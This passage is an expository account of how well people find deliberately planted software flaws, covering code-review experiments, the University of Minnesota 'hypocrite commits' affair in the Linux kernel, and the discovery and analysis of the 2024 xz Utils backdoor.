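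The hired reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Perhaps some reported anything that looked doubtful, while others reported only what they were sure of. If so, choosing the reviewer who finds the most vulnerabilities may also mean choosing the one whose reports take the most work to check.

In both online experiments, years of professional programming did not significantly predict who found a flaw, but habits predicted it better. In the 2021 experiment, people who often reviewed code, or who thought about vulnerabilities while writing their own, were more likely to find the flaw on first reading. In the 2022 experiment, thinking about vulnerabilities while writing code was associated with finding the log leak but not with finding the MD5 flaw.

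Specialist knowledge may help. Before the 2022 experiment, the researchers piloted the review with two security engineers, who had five and two years of security experience, and both pointed out both flaws. Two people are too few to generalize from, but the difference between them and most developers is what we would expect if reviewers miss flaws because they don't know about particular dangers, rather than because they lack skill at reading code.

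In the 2022 experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the log leak, but for MD5 the link was too weak to be significant. This makes sense, because the name MD5 appears in the code and a reader either recognises it as a danger or doesn't. To find the leak, a reader has to work out what the logged query will contain when the program runs. Longer reading should help more with flaws that take several steps to understand, though two flaws are not enough to establish that.

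### Flaws that someone wanted to hide

Real saboteurs try to hide their flaws, and so did students in a 2003 graduate course on computer security at Rice University. Their teachers had written Hack-a-Vote, a simple electronic voting program of about 2,000 lines. Working in pairs, the students spent two weeks planting flaws that could rig or ruin an election without anyone noticing. Each pair then had one week to audit the programs of two other pairs. The students already knew the original program, but the rules forbade them to compare the files with it directly.

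The auditors therefore knew that each program contained at least one planted flaw, but not where it was or what it did. This is a grade-one flag, although on a very small system. Two pairs audited each program. About two-thirds of the flaws were found by both pairs, and all but one of the rest were found by one pair. These figures imply that an average pair working alone found between two-thirds and five-sixths of the flaws. Adding a second pair cut the misses from at least a sixth of the flaws to a single flaw. The missed flaw was an extra option for starting the voting terminal that disconnected it from the console that authorises voters.

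These students did much better than the developers who looked for an unchecked number in 140 lines, even though they had far more code to read and somebody had tried to fool them. One reason may be that they had days instead of a single sitting. They had also just spent two weeks thinking like the attacker, on the same program. They remembered the clean version and could notice a changed part without understanding why it was dangerous. It may also have helped that the code was clean and well commented, and that the rules did not allow drastic alterations.

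However, the students had other courses and could not audit full time, so a professional with a week to spare might do better on the same program. But professionals seldom audit programs as short as 2,000 lines. One commercial voting machine of the time had more than 50,000 lines of code, and an outside auditor would not have remembered an honest version, as the students did. Only twelve students took part, so the fractions are based on a small number of flaws.

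Ernst, Just and colleagues (2014), in *Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store*, tried to make the auditor's job easier instead of testing how well auditors do without help. Their scheme for checking phone apps gives the vendor and the app store's auditor the work that is easy for each of them. The vendor declares which kinds of data the app uses and where it may send them. A program checks that the code keeps to the declaration, and the auditor decides whether the declaration makes sense for that kind of app. For example, an auditor can easily see that a torch app has no reason to send an address book anywhere, even if they might never find the code that steals it.

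Red teams, playing the attacker, supplied 72 apps averaging 8,000 lines of code each. They had access to the tool's source code and documentation, and they put malicious functions designed specifically to defeat this sort of analysis in 57 of the apps. The method detected 82% of the malicious apps (about 47 of the 57), and 96% of those whose harm involved sending data where it should not go. Nearly all of the ten or so it missed did some other kind of harm.

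That is a strong result against informed opponents, on larger programs than in any of the other studies. But it measures people and a tool together, and the tool checks for only one broad class of harm. Because 15 of the apps were not malicious, reviewers could not assume that every program was, as they could in the Rice exercise. Neither percentage counts false alarms among those 15.

The results in the table are not a ranking, because the difficulty of the flaws varied as much as the reviewers did.

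| Study | Grade of flag | Reviewers | Code and time | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues, 2021, first reading | None | 146 people, mostly developers | About 140 lines, own pace | SQL injection 65%, unchecked number 21% |
| The same, second reading | Two | The 80 who had missed the flaw | The same lines, own pace | SQL injection 46%, unchecked number 13% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022, no instruction | None | 33 people, mostly software engineers | 160 lines, own pace | Log leak 3%, MD5 21% |
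| The same, told to focus on security | None | 41 people from the same pool | The same | Log leak 46%, MD5 61% |
| The same, with either checklist | None | 76 people from the same pool | The same | Log leak 46%, MD5 63% |
| Berkeley dissertation | None, but hired to review security | 30 hired reviewers | A small web application | Nobody found all seven |
| Rice exercise | One | Pairs of graduate students | 2,000 lines, one week for two programs | One pair, two-thirds to five-sixths; two pairs together, all but one flaw |
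| Ernst and colleagues | One | Researchers with a checking tool | 72 apps of 8,000 lines on average | 82% of malicious apps |

Several features of these experiments probably make people look better at finding flaws than they would be at work. The programs were short and self-contained, and the participants knew they were being studied. Those in the online experiments had also volunteered. In 2022, 522 people opened the experiment's website and 357 of them left without finishing, so the results describe the more persistent minority. On the other hand, a volunteer whose reward is a five-dollar donation to charity has less reason to be careful than a developer whose own product is at risk, as Braz and colleagues acknowledge. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the percentages should not be applied to real projects.

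### Found but not understood

In the Rice exercise, some pairs found a planted flaw but failed to work out what it did. One such flaw was in the vote-counting code, which kept a separate total for each candidate. The students who planted it had changed the rule for deciding whether two candidates were the same person. If one candidate's name began with the whole of another's, the program could treat them as the same person. One of them would then receive the votes for both, and the other would disappear from the results.

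An auditor could see that somebody had rewritten the rule for comparing candidates, and that this was odd. To confirm the flaw, the auditor had to connect the rule with the way the program stores its totals, and then think of an election in which two candidates' names would trigger the flaw. The planted code also had a bug, which may have made it harder to analyse. If a saboteur's code contains mistakes, an investigator may describe exactly what it does and still not recognise what it was meant to do.

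The auditors in that case noticed and located the suspicious code but did not confirm that it was flawed. An experiment that awards a point for marking the right line would count this as a success. On a real project, the outcome would depend on what the reviewer did next. The reviewer might restore the original rule, removing the flaw without understanding it, or might decide that the new rule was odd but harmless and leave it in place.

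The experiments mostly measure how people find flaws, so they provide little evidence about how well people confirm a flaw that someone else has pointed out. Both online experiments came close to testing confirmation. At the end, the researchers showed each participant where the flaw was, what type it was and why it was dangerous, which amounts to a grade-three flag. They then asked whether the participant had found it and why. One person who had missed the SQL injection even after the warning answered, "I didn't know that this was a vulnerability."

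That participant apparently accepted the explanation, but it was true and came from the experiment's organisers. The researchers could have measured how often people believe a mistaken flag or reject a correct one by mixing in some false explanations and asking participants which were right. In the 2021 experiment, the software was already recording how long each person spent on every step.

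## What did it take to recheck the Linux patches after the hypocrite commits?

The organisers of those experiments knew where they had put each flaw, so they could tell afterwards who had missed it. In April 2021, Linux kernel developers had to search several hundred commits for planted flaws without knowing whether there were any. Most of the commits came from researchers at the University of Minnesota, two of whom had described in a paper how they submitted deliberately bad patches to the kernel.

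### Five patches, two false names

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu wanted to show that a stranger could get a vulnerability past the kernel's reviewers. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, uses the term "hypocrite commit" for a small patch that repairs a minor fault but creates a much more serious one. In August 2020 they sent five patches to the kernel's public mailing lists from two Gmail accounts, under the names George Acosta and James Bond. The maintainers, the developers responsible for particular parts of the kernel, did not know they were part of an experiment.

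Other people learned of the study in November, when a security conference accepted the paper and Lu posted the abstract on Twitter. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a group of security professionals and academics told the conference's chairs that the study appeared to experiment on human subjects. Wu and Lu had simplified the code in the paper and removed the function names, so readers could not easily identify the patches.

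On 6 April 2021, after months of silence from the group, its member Aditya Pakki sent a patch for the kernel's network file system under his own name. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) recounts that one developer questioned the patch the next day and another rejected it the day after. On 20 April, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, told Pakki to stop sending patches he knew to be invalid. Another developer, Leon Romanovsky, had looked at four of Pakki's accepted patches and reported that three added security holes.

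Pakki denied any bad intent. He said the patches came from a new static analyser, a program that looks for bugs in code without running it, and that it was evidently not very accurate. Kroah-Hartman did not believe him and told maintainers to reject anything from a umn.edu address by default. On 21 April he posted 190 reverts, which are commits that undo earlier ones. Another 68 of the university's commits needed sorting out by hand.

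Pakki had been telling the truth. By 22 April the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of ten kernel developers, had said that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith, but the maintainers had already begun to recheck the university's work.

### What happened to the five patches

The board published its findings on 5 May in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021), which lists the five patches with the times of the emails. The numbers below are the researchers' own, and the rows are in the order they sent the patches.

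| Patch | Sent (UTC) | First reply | Outcome, according to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 August 2020 | None listed | Ignored, because developers had realised that "James Bond" was a false name |
| 2 | 9 August | After 7 hours | Rejected as invalid; it copied an earlier bad patch |
| 1 | 21 August | After 7 days | Accepted into the kernel; the change was valid |
| 3 | 21 August | After 4½ hours | Found incorrect; the reviewer suggested corrections and the sender ignored them |
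| 4 | 21 August | After 6 days | Found incorrect; the sender admitted the mistake and apologised |

Patch 5 was probably an honest repair. The researchers said they had accidentally sent it from the wrong account, and the board found support for this. The function it changed appeared in a list of bugs in another of the group's papers, and Wu had already tried to fix the same function under his own name.

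Patch 1 was meant to do harm but turned out to be a good change. According to the board, this was because the researchers had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works. They asked about the patch after the maintainer had accepted it and were told it was fine.

That leaves three patches with real flaws, none of which got into the kernel. The reply times are only a rough guide to how long reviewers took to judge the patches, since they include the time each email sat unread. Patches 2 and 3 show that a reviewer could reach a verdict within hours without having been warned.

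None of this showed that the flaws were deliberate. The reviewer of patch 3 took the sender for a beginner and tried to teach them. Developers noticed during the review of patch 2 that James Bond was not a real name, but less than two weeks later a maintainer still read patch 4 from the same account and suggested improvements. The sender also apologized, as one would expect an honest newcomer to do. In public, at least, the three patches passed for ordinary mistakes until people connected them with the paper, eight months after the researchers sent them.

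### The researchers told it differently

Wu and Lu wrote in their paper that they had submitted three bad patches. In Wu and Lu (2020), *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, they wrote that as soon as a maintainer replied with something like "looks good", they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supplied a correct one. They said they did this in all three cases and that none of the bad patches became a commit.

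According to the board, maintainers themselves found fault with the three bad patches. They approved only patch 1, which was valid and became a commit. Patch 1 appears to be one of the three patches in the paper, since one of those also prints an error message. The board wrote that it was not clear why the researchers had called patch 1 incorrect.

The disagreement was never fully resolved. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota department accepted that there were four deliberate patches, one of them valid, but still maintained that reviewers or researchers had stopped all four before they got past review. That is wrong for patch 1.

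The board's version is much better supported because the emails are public and carry timestamps. Wu and Lu's paper did not give a result for each submission, although Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, remarked that three submissions are "not hard to measure and quantify". The researchers had an ethical reason for leaving the patches out, since the emails would have identified the maintainers who answered, but this also kept anyone from checking the central claim. Outsiders tracked down the email threads on 21 April 2021, and the researchers published the details six days later, after asking the people in those threads for consent.

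However, the maintainers may not have confirmed every planted flaw. LWN reported in a 29 April update, which destinyland quoted in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, that they did not always reject the patches because of the planted bug. Rejecting a patch for another reason keeps the flaw out at first, but a persistent attacker could fix what the maintainer objected to and resubmit the patch with the flaw intact.

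### A suspect but no line

The recheck began because Kroah-Hartman suspected a group of authors. He could not say which of their commits was bad, let alone which line. His suspicion was a grade-one flag, although it came with a list of commits to search.

Searching by email address was a poor way to draw up that list. The deliberate patches had come from Gmail accounts, so a search for umn.edu addresses missed all of them, while returning commits from 2006, long before the research group existed. The board therefore also searched for the researchers' names and their other addresses. It still missed an account that a visiting student had used to send four patches, none of which were accepted. The university pointed this out after the report appeared.

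The first part of the review covered Kroah-Hartman's 190 reverts, which had to be read even though he had called them the easy ones. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the board member Ted Ts'o explained that developers examined each original commit. Kroah-Hartman dropped the revert if the commit was valid and kept the revert if it was faulty, and someone added a proper fix where necessary. Board members checked the commits that had come from other addresses.

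Some readers thought this was too careful. One argued under the same LWN article that reverting everything would be prudent at the first sign of foul play, and another replied that nobody should do so blindly. The second reader had the better case. According to LWN's update, almost all the university's patches addressed a real problem, though often an obscure one. Reverting them all would have brought hundreds of old bugs back into the kernel to remove planted flaws that turned out not to exist.

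The board's report came out 14 days after the first reverts. Ten board members signed it, and by David Wheeler's count they thanked 85 other developers. The reviewers checked an average of about 31 commits a day, or about five per developer thanked over the whole period. Nobody seems to have recorded how many hours this took. Most of the commits had titles that described one small repair, such as fixing a memory leak, but even a small change can take a long time to check. The kernel developer Willy Tarreau commented under Edge's article that verifying a claimed bug means repeating the analysis its author should have done, which he called "extremely time-consuming".

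These were the results:

| Verdict | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 349 | 80.2% |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 | 9.0% |
| Incorrect, but other developers had already repaired or reverted it | 25 | 5.7% |
| No longer relevant, because the code was gone | 12 | 2.8% |
| Older than the research group | 9 | 2.1% |
| Incorrect and removed at its author's request | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 435 | 100% |

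The 39 commits in the second row include patch 1, which the board judged valid. It was on the list for removal because it was submitted under a false name. The other 38 were honest mistakes, as far as anyone could tell.

A few of the 349 commits may have deserved a different verdict. The key to the board's list describes them as "apparently correct", and nobody mixed in commits with known flaws to measure how many the reviewers would miss. Kernel maintainers know their own code far better than the volunteers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues knew the code they reviewed, so the maintainers probably missed fewer flaws, but it is hard to say how many fewer.

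### 109 commits for each deliberate patch

Developers rechecked 435 commits and found no planted flaw that worked. The researchers had sent four patches in bad faith, which comes to about 109 commits per patch. This ratio makes the recheck look more efficient than it was, because three of the four patches had never entered the kernel and could not have been among the 435. The fourth was among them but was harmless, and outsiders had already found it by looking for the email threads.

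The recheck did find ordinary bugs. Of the 435 commits checked, 38 (about one in 11) contained honest mistakes that still needed fixing. Other people had already dealt with another 25 faulty commits, and the author of one more had withdrawn it, bringing the total to 64 (15%). The number of reverts kept changing as developers looked more closely. LWN's editor counted 42 on 29 April and the board counted 39 a week later, while Sharma, in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, reported a final total of 37. Kroah-Hartman submitted the reverts about a month after the ban, in a set of fixes for Linux 5.13 (Slashdot, *Linux 5.13 Reverts and Fixes Problematic University of Minnesota Patches*).

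Someone expecting sabotage might see 64 faulty commits from one research group as a campaign. Romanovsky's first sample of Pakki's work seemed to confirm that suspicion, but it covered only four patches. Kroah-Hartman noticed that other developers had already undone or corrected some of the university's commits, and took this as proof that the commits were "almost universally wrong". The full count found that about 80% were correct. Both men already distrusted the people whose work they were reading.

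The flawed patches were also hard to tell apart by reading them, because each one, honest or not, offered a small, plausible repair. One of Pakki's patches from April 2021 contained an honest mistake but passed review and entered the kernel, and he later withdrew it. His colleagues had deliberately tried to get a bad change accepted, but ended up contributing a good one. The kernel developer Al Viro, commenting on LWN's *An update on the UMN affair* (2021), asked for evidence that malicious patches have any recognisable feature that innocent mistakes lack, and the board's results contain none.

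The evidence that cleared the group came mostly from outside the code. The board could match most of the commits to six earlier papers on finding bugs, and their authors had used their own names. The researchers also stated that no other patches belonged to the experiment. A determined saboteur could have said the same, so the developers still had to check the commits. But they did not have to determine anyone's motives before repairing the kernel, because the board had decided to remove flawed patches "regardless of intent".

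Nobody rechecked 435 commits from another university or a company in the same way, so we can't tell whether 15% is unusually bad. The board still thought the group's patches needed to improve, and recommended that an experienced developer review any new ones before the university sent them.

### Did review work?

The board concluded that the kernel's review process had "worked as intended" against the malicious patches. Kroah-Hartman told fellow maintainers much the same thing that September, saying that "the university sent some crap patches, we caught them" (Corbet, 2021, *Looking back at the UMN episode*).

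This fairly describes what happened to the three bad patches, but it is weak evidence about review in general. If half of all such patches got through, reviewers would still stop three in a row one time in eight. One of the three was also easier to recognise because it copied a patch that developers had seen before. The same review process had let in the 64 faulty commits. Those commits don't give a success rate, because we don't know how many of the group's honest mistakes review had stopped, but they show that a flawed patch from this group could get in.

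Wu and Lu gave much more pessimistic figures. They estimated that maintainers catch between 19.4% and 56.6% of a certain class of memory error, depending on the circumstances. They based this on errors of that class from 2015 to 2020, all apparently accidental, rather than on their experiment. They divided the number of errors that reviewers had blocked by the number of blocked and merged errors they knew about. They argued that the true rates must be lower, since some merged errors remain undiscovered. This is reasonable, but their count of blocked errors may also be incomplete, which would push the rates up. The figures describe how often reviewers catch honest mistakes. Someone who chooses where to put a flaw might get it past reviewers more often, or might do as badly as whoever wrote patch 1.

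Running the experiment without permission made it harder to learn from. In *An open letter to the Linux community*, Lu (2021) apologised for using maintainers as subjects without permission and explained that the researchers had not asked because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout for bad patches. This was a real difficulty, since a warning can greatly change what reviewers find. But the researchers could have asked a few of the kernel's leaders without telling the individual reviewers. Those leaders could then have kept an independent record of what was sent and how each reviewer responded, so nobody would have had to reconstruct it from old emails.

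Lu also wrote that, as far as the group could tell, all 190 patches under review were correct when they submitted them. The board's count does not support this, though an author can mistakenly believe a patch is correct.

On 29 April, a week after the board had said that the recent patches seemed honest, Kroah-Hartman's notice on a new batch of reverts still described commits from umn.edu addresses as submitted in "bad faith". The day after the board's report, the kernel developer Pavel Machek objected in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) that there had been no deception in 2021, and asked whether the kernel developers owed the university an apology as well. He did not dispute the board's findings. Kroah-Hartman's notice was also inaccurate about 2020, because the deliberately flawed patches had not come from umn.edu addresses.

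Kees Cook, who had posted the report for the board, conceded that the wording was "sub-optimal". In a reply that Machek quoted in a second message, Cook proposed a version that would have separated the intentional flaws from the unintentional ones. Three days later he thanked the university's researchers for the bugs they had fixed.

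## How long did it take to understand the xz backdoor?

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch to a small project called xz Utils. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of xz containing a backdoor. An engineer noticed one of its side effects within days but didn't investigate it for a month. He then took a few days to work out that somebody had tampered with xz, and Debian removed the new version about a day after he reported it. Specialists took another two and a half weeks to explain most of what the backdoor did.

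### A helpful stranger

xz Utils compresses files so that they take up less space. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, unpaid and in his spare time. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed what happened next from public emails and commits. According to Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Jia Tan's early patches seem fine even in retrospect. From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list that progress was too slow, and urged Collin to hand over to somebody else. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health issues and that xz was a hobby. By the end of June he was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer". Six months later Jia Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 Jia Tan also built the releases.

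On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added test files containing hidden compiled code to the project. Compression projects need damaged and unusual files for testing, and nobody expects to be able to read them. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day. Its release package, the bundle from which Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora build their own copies, included an altered build script that was not in the project's public repository. The script extracted the hidden code from the test files and built it into liblzma, the part of xz that other programs use.

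The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that lets administrators log in to a remote machine. Although sshd doesn't use xz directly, several distributions had modified it to load another library, which loads liblzma.

### The first warnings led nowhere

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was not involved with xz. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he recalled that some of his automated tests began to fail on about 27 February because a memory checker reported that a program had accessed memory it should not have. He investigated until he ran out of time, then silenced the warning, hoping a newer version would fix the problem. He later reread the report and thought it had contained enough information to find the cause, he told Oxide and Friends (2024), a podcast about computing.

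According to Cox, Red Hat's distributions also began to show errors from the same memory checker on 4 March, in the function through which the backdoor starts. This was an unusually precise grade-two flag. But developers normally take such a flag to the maintainer, who in this case was Jia Tan. Jia Tan had been emailing a Fedora developer since 27 February to get the new version adopted. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a supposed fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection. The next day Jia Tan replaced the test files with a version of the backdoor that no longer caused the errors, and released xz 5.6.1.

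Users of another distribution, Gentoo, had reported crashes on the day 5.6.0 came out, but Cox thinks these came from an unintentional bug in the same release rather than the backdoor. Anyone who followed the reports would have seen a responsive maintainer dealing with a faulty new feature.

### From a busy processor to a backdoor

Freund was measuring a tiny difference in PostgreSQL's speed and wanted the machine to be otherwise idle, but sshd kept using the processor, even though it was only rejecting strangers with wrong usernames. He ran a profiler, which records where a program spends its time. It traced the activity to liblzma but could not identify the functions involved, and he then remembered the warning from February. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026) takes its title from the popular version of the story, in which Freund noticed that logging in took half a second too long. The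 book tells the story that way, but Freund has called it a myth.

He was sure within a couple of hours that something was wrong, and sent his first report a few days later. He spent much of the time in between locating the problem. The backdoor switched itself off when he started sshd by hand or ran it under some debugging tools. The problem also disappeared when he built xz from the public repository, because the script was only in the release package. He assumed he had built it wrongly. Even with the right files, the problem sometimes vanished from one build to the next, apparently because of faults in the attacker's work. The half-second delay helped him check quickly whether the backdoor was active, since a rejected login took 0.8 seconds with it and 0.3 without.

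Freund first thought the problem came from Debian, because he saw the script in Debian's copy of the source. He then found it in the original release packages and looked up who had added the test files. It was Jia Tan, who was also the project's security contact, so Freund could no longer report the problem to the project in the usual way.

The sources differ by a day on when Freund reported the backdoor. In its account of the response, Red Hat reports that he wrote to Debian's security team on 27 March, whereas Cox writes that he contacted both Debian and a private mailing list for distributors on 28 March. Freund wrote that he had contacted Debian first and the list later, so Red Hat's date for the first message and Cox's for the second are probably both right. Debian adopted version 5.6.1 on 27 March, and Freund doubts that he would have figured out the backdoor if he had already been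 running that version.

The public learned of the backdoor at 15:51 UTC on 29 March from Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. The message was a grade-three flag with part of a grade four. Freund named the files, printed the hidden script and gave commands anyone could use to reproduce the slowdown. He also showed that the backdoor redirected a function that sshd uses to check login keys, but he had not established what the backdoor looked for before letting someone in. He wrote, "I am *not* a security researcher, nor a reverse engineer" (someone who works out what compiled code does).

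By then there was little doubt about intent. The kernel developers of 2003 knew exactly what the two lines in wait4 did but had to argue about whether they could be a mistake. With xz, the sabotage was plain before anyone knew what it was for, because nobody unpacks hidden code from a fake test file by accident. The only innocent explanation left for Jia Tan was that somebody had taken over their computer. Freund thought this less likely, because Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes with other people.

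### Removing it took little understanding

Nobody had to finish analysing the backdoor before removing it. Debian went back to an older version of xz on 28 March, the day before the public warning. When the security researcher Tavis Ormandy asked on the mailing list why distributors had held back news of a patch, Freund replied, "What patch? You mean going back to an older version?" Freund told the podcast Oxide and Friends that it was enough to know that the strange code ran during a login.

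Deciding how long to keep the backdoor secret was harder. A security developer known as Solar Designer, who moderates the public list, proposed a one-day delay. He explained in a message on 29 March 2024 that distributors could use the day to prepare clean packages, that new findings were still coming in, and that nobody knew how the attacker would react. Ormandy would have preferred to discuss the backdoor publicly at once. Freund supported a short delay, partly because he feared that any criminal who read his message might be able to use the backdoor. That fear turned out to be unfounded, but nobody had yet done the analysis that would have shown this.

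Anyone could replace the affected library in minutes, but not knowing what the backdoor did also created much more work. Red Hat treated all its machines that had run an affected version of Fedora as tainted and had them reinstalled or replaced. Debian stopped building packages on 30 March so that it could rebuild the machines used to build them. Red Hat had assigned developers, penetration testers and analysts to investigate both how far the code had spread and what it did at the same time. Eventually, 48 organisations shared their findings through a joint online ticket that Red Hat had started with help from the American cybersecurity agency CISA.

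Going back to an older version was also less reassuring than it seemed. Debian's replacement was based on xz 5.4.5, and Collin had made his last release at 5.4.1, so the replacement was Jia Tan's work too. As with the Minnesota patches, developers faced a long list of commits from a suspect author, but this time the author really was a saboteur.

Another planted flaw turned up among those commits. On 28 February, Jia Tan had changed how xz checks whether a computer supports Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can access. The change contained a typo that made the check always fail, so xz ran without that protection. Cox lists Collin as the committer and suspects that he missed the typo. From another author, it would have passed for an accident, much like the single equals sign of 2003. Cox could not say what purpose Jia Tan had for it.

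### What the compiled code did

Freund had examined the whole library. Before the public warning, Florian Weimer extracted the injected part, which made it much easier for others to study. It was still compiled code, and its author had disguised all the readable text in it, which is usually where reverse engineers start.

Even so, analysts knew what the backdoor did within 28 hours of the warning. By 19:46 UTC on 30 March, Patrakov (2024) had relayed to the mailing list a summary by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had been watching several people reverse-engineer the code. The backdoor checked incoming data for a signature made with a particular secret key and, if it found one, ran the command that came with it. Nobody without the key could use the backdoor. Freund later remembered this discovery taking between three days and a week, but the date on Patrakov's message shows that it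 was faster.

A programmer with the username amlweems published a working demonstration of the backdoor on 1 April. It used a copy altered to accept a different key, because only the attacker had the secret key needed to run the original attack.

Some of the early explanations were incomplete or wrong. Valsorda's summary, which he had labelled preliminary, said the backdoor let an attacker run commands but not bypass the login. On 6 April a researcher called blasty found that it could also bypass the login, and logged in with an arbitrary password. Zdrnja (2024), in *The amazingly scary xz sshd backdoor*, had found a function that searched sshd's log messages for usernames and addresses, and wondered whether it was collecting them. He could not trace it further and guessed that he could spend two more weeks on the code. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky later concluded in Securelist's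 *XZ backdoor* that the function instead hid the attacker's visits by replacing records of successful logins with failed ones. Zdrnja had found the right code and described what it read but not its purpose, much like the Rice students who found the altered vote counter.

Kaspersky's analysts found that the backdoor seemed to generate the attacker's public key before a private key existed, which should be impossible. They searched the source code of several cryptographic libraries for an explanation and found none. Eventually they realised that the public key was an ordinary one that the backdoor's author had stored in disguised form.

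On 17 April Jacob Bachmeyer, a reader of the mailing list, pointed out that none of the known functions explained why a running sshd should be slow to reject a login, and concluded that there was "almost certainly more yet to be uncovered". This was a good argument for another hidden function in the code. But less than 12 hours later Matt Johnston replied that recent versions of sshd restart themselves for every connection, so the backdoor's slow start-up happened each time. Bachmeyer withdrew the suspicion. Without someone who knew this about sshd, people might have searched for a second backdoor for weeks.

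The date by which people understood the backdoor is a matter of judgement, but 16 April is reasonable. That day, Solar Designer posted an update on the analyses. The best early analysis, by a researcher called smx-smx, had hardly changed since 31 March, and the security company Binarly had produced a much more detailed one.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Who took it | Main skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 27 February | Saw a memory error and set it aside | Freund | Routine testing |
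| Late March, over a few days | Traced odd processor use to tampering in xz | Freund | Measuring performance |
| 28 March | Went back to an older version | Debian | Ordinary packaging |
| 29 March | Warned the public | Freund | |
| 30 March | Found that it runs commands for the holder of one key | Several reverse engineers | Compiled code, cryptography |
| 1 April | Published a working demonstration | amlweems | The same |
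| 6 April | Logged in with an arbitrary password | blasty | The same, and the internals of sshd |
| By 16 April | Published a detailed analysis | Binarly | Compiled code |
| By about midsummer | Explained the disguised key and the false log entries | Kaspersky | The same |

Nobody seems to have recorded how many hours the analysis took. Few flaws attract as much skilled help as this one did. Many analysts worked in parallel, some for fun over the Easter weekend, so the total effort was probably far more than 18 days of one person's time.

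### Openness or luck?

Red Hat concluded that the episode showed the strength of the open-source community, and there is a good case for that. Freund was an outsider to the project, yet he could compare the release package with the repository, find out who had added the test files, and notice that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. If xz had been closed-source, he could have seen that it was wasting processor time but would have had to ask its maker why. After the warning, people who didn't share an employer examined the same file and corrected each other's mistakes in public.

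However, nobody had raised the alarm by reading the code, which had been public for five weeks. Red Hat looked up the injected file on VirusTotal, which checks files against many antivirus programs, and found that it was unknown there. Bryan Cantrill, a host of Oxide and Friends, argued that openness had at least forced the attacker to work hard to keep the script out of the repository. Freund thought that Jia Tan could have put the script in the repository and nobody would have noticed.

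Freund attributes much of the discovery to luck. It "really required a lot of coincidences", he wrote in *A backdoor in xz*, a comment thread on LWN (Freund, 2024), and he told the Microsoft podcast that "with the same set of skills, I didn't find it the first time". He happened to be measuring speed for that PostgreSQL release instead of polishing his own code. His server had slower cores than a laptop, and he had switched off the feature that speeds them up for short bursts, so the spikes lasted longer. He had also disabled password logins; otherwise he might have attributed the processor use to normal password checking. The backdoor was slow mostly because its author had overdone the disguise.

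The attacker may also have been in a hurry. Developers of systemd, which manages start-up on most Linux distributions, were planning to stop loading liblzma by default, which would have cut the backdoor off from sshd. Freund suspects that the attacker rushed the release because of this plan, and that the rush made the backdoor slow. The formal proposal came five days after version 5.6.0, too late to have prompted that release, but Cox notes two public mentions of the idea in late January. If Freund is right, some of what looks like luck came from routine cleanup by developers who didn't know about the attack.

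Freund is unsure whether someone else would have found the backdoor. He doesn't think the slow version would have gone undetected for years, but a later version that took only a few milliseconds might have stayed hidden until somebody investigated an actual break-in. He said this before Kaspersky described the false log entries, which would have made such an investigation harder.

On this evidence, the backdoor was flagged by luck and confirmed quickly because the code was open. But confirmation took only days if we count from Freund's second attempt. Red Hat's distributions had reported errors on 4 March that pointed to the right function, in code that was just as open, and the matter rested for more than three weeks because the maintainer had an explanation. The difference in late March was that Freund did not accept an innocent explanation and had time to keep looking.

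### What nobody knows

Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind Jia Tan. Cox reports that many of the email addresses involved, including those of the people who pressed Collin to step aside, appear nowhere else online, even in stolen data. Thomas Roccia, a security researcher at Microsoft, doubted in 2024 that anyone would ever know who was responsible, and Mastronardi's book, updated in July 2026, still describes the operator as unidentified. Many people suspect an intelligence agency because of the operation's patience and cost, which is plausible, but there is little other evidence for it. From reading the code, Freund had the impression that several people wrote it, with less experienced ones overusing techniques that someone more skilled had developed.

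It is also unclear whether anyone used the backdoor. It had mainly reached test versions of distributions and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which always ships the latest software. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* judged that it was apparently caught in time, but warned that it was too soon to be sure. Red Hat found no evidence of further tampering on affected systems. The short time and the small number of exposed machines are reassuring, but clean logs are not much reassurance given what the backdoor did to logging.

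Some parts of the backdoor are still unexplained. It tries to redirect a third function, which is missing from the version of sshd that Kaspersky examined. Kaspersky's analysts suggest that this may be left over from one of the attacker's tools or meant for a rare or outdated version. Roccia described a feature in the second release that looked for more test files with a certain marking, perhaps so that the attacker could extend the backdoor later, but no such files are known.

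### Imitators and leftovers

The developers of sshd soon wrote their own replacement for the feature that had made distributions load the extra library, and systemd's developers changed their library to load such libraries only when needed. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reported receiving a series of emails urging it to fix "critical vulnerabilities" in one of its projects and to make the senders maintainers. The emails gave no details of any vulnerability, and Bachmeyer thought they came from ordinary criminals who had copied the idea but lacked the patience to carry it out. A vague flag can itself be part of an attack, because it puts pressure on a maintainer without providing anything to check.

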